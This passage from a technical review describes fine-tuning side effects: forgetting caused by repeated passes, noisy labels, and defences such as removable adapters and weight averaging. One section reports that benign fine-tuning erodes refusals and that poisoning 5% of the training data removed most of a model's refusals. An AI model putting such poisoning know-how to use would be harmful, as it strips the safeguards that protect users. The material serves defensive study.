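|---|---|---|
| Selective low-rank update | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| Full update | 89.4% | 84.1% |
| Low-rank update applied to all images alike | 87.7% | 82.2% |

The last row suggests that the selectivity protected the unaffected images, since a low-rank update without it did no better than the full update.

### Repeating the same examples

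Long training can erode general abilities even when answer quality on the new task does not decline. O'Neill and colleagues trained two language models of 8 billion parameters for one, two, four or eight passes through 5,000 examples. Loss on held-out examples was lowest after about two passes. After that, an automatic judge found no reliable improvement in answer quality, but no decline either.

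IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. Qwen3-8B followed 78% of them before training. After a full update on customer-support examples, it followed 73% with two passes and 34% with eight. IFEval scores fell with extra passes in about half of the combinations of model, task and method, and LoRA lowered scores by amounts similar to those from full updates. After the longest training on one customer's task, judged scores on the other three customers' tasks had also fallen, by 5 to 44 points.

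The two-pass limit doesn't apply directly to a tiny sample, because eight passes through 50 examples show the model only 400 examples in total, counting repeats, while two passes through 5,000 show it 10,000. The learning rate matters too. In a single comparison over eight passes, IFEval accuracy was 39% when the rate declined during training and 15% when it stayed constant.

### Weaker safety behaviour

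Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later training can weaken this behaviour even if the new data are harmless. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported this effect with ordinary, widely used datasets. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) measured it in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. After LoRA training on ordinary tasks, the models gave harmful answers to 19–31% of harmful requests, up from 1–5%. Small datasets can also have this effect. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier work in which 100 harmless examples were sometimes enough.

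The effect on safety varies between models and datasets. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models with LoRA. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes over the training data, then less common. After five passes, only the smallest model was worse on average than before training. In one test in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), LoRA training on harmless data raised a model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%.

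Some of the measured damage to safety may actually be a loss of coherence. After training on multiple-choice questions, some of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' models answered safety questions with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these replies as unsafe. A site that tests safety after an update should have a person read some of the answers.

### Wrong labels

A wrong label has much more influence in a small sample than in a large one. In a sample of 16, each example supplies about 6% of the gradient if the model is equally unsure about all of them, but that share changes as the model learns. Suppose there are two classes, and the model gives the 15 correct labels a probability of 99% and the one wrong label 1%. The error is then 0.01 on each correct label and 0.99 on the wrong one. If the examples' features are of similar size, the wrong label supplies 87% of the combined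 size of the gradients. With one wrong label among 1,600, it would supply 6%.

A good source model makes this problem appear earlier. If it starts out 90% sure of the true answer for all 16 examples, the wrong label supplies 38% of the pull at the first step. The wrong label may also cause more forgetting. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives an upper bound on the forgetting per step, whose main term grows with the learning rate times the square root of the loss. That term is 6.6 times as large for a label the model gives a probability of 1% as for one it gives 90%.

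Even a carefully labelled dataset is likely to contain at least one mistake. If 5% of labels are wrong, a random sample of 16 has a 56% chance of containing at least one wrong label, and a sample of 50 has a 92% chance.

Stopping early helps because networks tend to learn correct labels first. According to *Can VLM Pseudo-Labels Train a Time-Series QA Model That Outperforms the VLM?* (2025), earlier studies found that networks overfit wrong labels only after the gradients from the correct ones have faded. Random errors also partly cancel in a large batch, but consistent errors don't. If a technician always mistakes one cell type for another, the model will learn the mistake as if the cell type's definition had changed, and the sample alone can't show whether it's a mistake or a real change.

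Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, argues that LoRA limits the damage because it can't memorise every possible set of labels. For a weight matrix of $d$ by $k$ and rank $r$, the proof applies once the number of examples exceeds

$$r(d+k-r).$$

The argument requires about 131,000 examples for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, and 8,191 even at rank 1, so it offers no protection with a sample of 50. Steele also leaves a thorough comparison with full updates to future work.

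Measured losses in few-shot training can be modest when few labels are wrong. Lamaakal and colleagues corrupted part of the adaptation set and gave LoRA a score that combined its accuracy on cases where definitions had changed with its accuracy on cases where they hadn't.

| Wrong labels | Combined score with LoRA |
|---|---|
| None | 84.2 |
| 5% | 83.4 |
| 10% | 82.2 |
| 20% | 79.8 |
| 30% | 76.9 |

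An average over many classes can hide serious damage to one of them. With four images per class, a single wrong label means a quarter of that class's examples are mislabelled. More images help even when many labels are wrong. *TecoPrompt* (2026) tested prompt tuning with half the labels wrong, and every method's accuracy rose steadily from one to 16 images per class.

Deliberate tampering can do more damage than random mistakes. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports tests in which making 5% of the training data harmful removed most of the models' refusals. That is one example in a sample of 20, so a site needs to control who can add examples.

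### Defences and their costs

A removable adapter makes it easier to undo or weaken an update, but it doesn't replace testing or careful labelling.

| Defence | Main cost | After a full update | With a separate adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the source weights | Storage | Keep a second full copy | Remove the adapter |
| Test old tasks before release | Labelled test data and computation | Run both models | Run one model with the adapter on and off |
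| Review the labels | Expert time | No difference | No difference |
| Discard temporary updates | A new update for every task | Restore every changed weight | Delete the adapter |
| Average old and new weights | Possible loss of the new skill | Combine two full copies | Scale the adapter |

The advantage disappears if the site merges the adapter into the weights and keeps no separate copy of the source model. Restoring the old model doesn't correct earlier predictions, so the site should record which version made each one.

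Testing on old tasks takes more examples than a target sample usually contains. If the update changes whether 10% of the answers are right, 100 test questions measure the change in accuracy with a standard error of about 3 points, and 1,000 questions reduce that to 1 point. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, 1,000 short test predictions take about as much computation as the LoRA update itself. That is reasonable for an update used at a site for months, but it is a lot of computation for one used on a single question. Discarding the single-question update afterwards also undoes any forgetting.

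With only 50 images, a second reviewer can check every label. Label disagreements can be common. In an audit of a public set of prompts with human safety labels, Alderete and colleagues found that 34 of the 219 test prompts that also appeared in the training data had a different label there. A reviewer short of time could start with the labels to which the source model assigns the lowest probability, because these have the largest gradients. But these labels may also reflect a real change in local definitions, so the reviewer should judge them without seeing the model's answer.

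Steele's method automates part of this review by training two adapters of different rank and flagging examples that only the larger one can fit. With 30% of labels wrong, it found 91% of the errors in a set of news articles, and 91% of its flags were correct. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it found only 60% of the errors. The method requires two training runs, and it is unlikely to work on a tiny sample because both adapters could memorise every label.

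Some defences act during training or use. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) penalises changes to the LoRA weights that matter for old tasks, which kept accuracy on those tasks about 4 points higher than ordinary LoRA did. It needs data that resemble the old tasks, and a strong penalty slows learning. Aliev and colleagues restore refusals by attaching a small network that screens each request, without changing the updated weights. This cut harmful answers to below 1% and changed task accuracy by less than 1% on average, but the system that generates these networks first needs training on many fine-tuned models.

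Averaging the weights requires no further training:

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}.$$

With LoRA, scaling down the update means using $W_0 + \alpha BA$ with $\alpha < 1$. This can preserve accuracy on the new task if the full update moved the logits further than necessary. Suppose the full update raises the correct answer's logit lead over its rival from −0.5 to 2.5. If the logits change in proportion to the weights, half the update gives a lead of 1, so the answer stays correct.

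*Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) averaged an image model's weights from before and after training on birds. Accuracy on the new task was 91.5%, compared with 91.1% for the fully updated model, and accuracy on a held-out bird dataset rose from 71.6% to 82.3%. This was a single run with one model.

Averaging is less useful when the new task needs most of the update. In *MemSFT*, Wang and colleagues scaled a LoRA update of Qwen3-14B to 40% of its strength. The model's general score was 83.1, close to the source model's 83.2, but its biology score fell from 32.1 to 19.1. Harmon and colleagues also found that merging models didn't reliably reduce forgetting. A site that uses averaging needs labelled examples of both old and new tasks to choose $\alpha$, and the new-task examples must come from outside the training sample.
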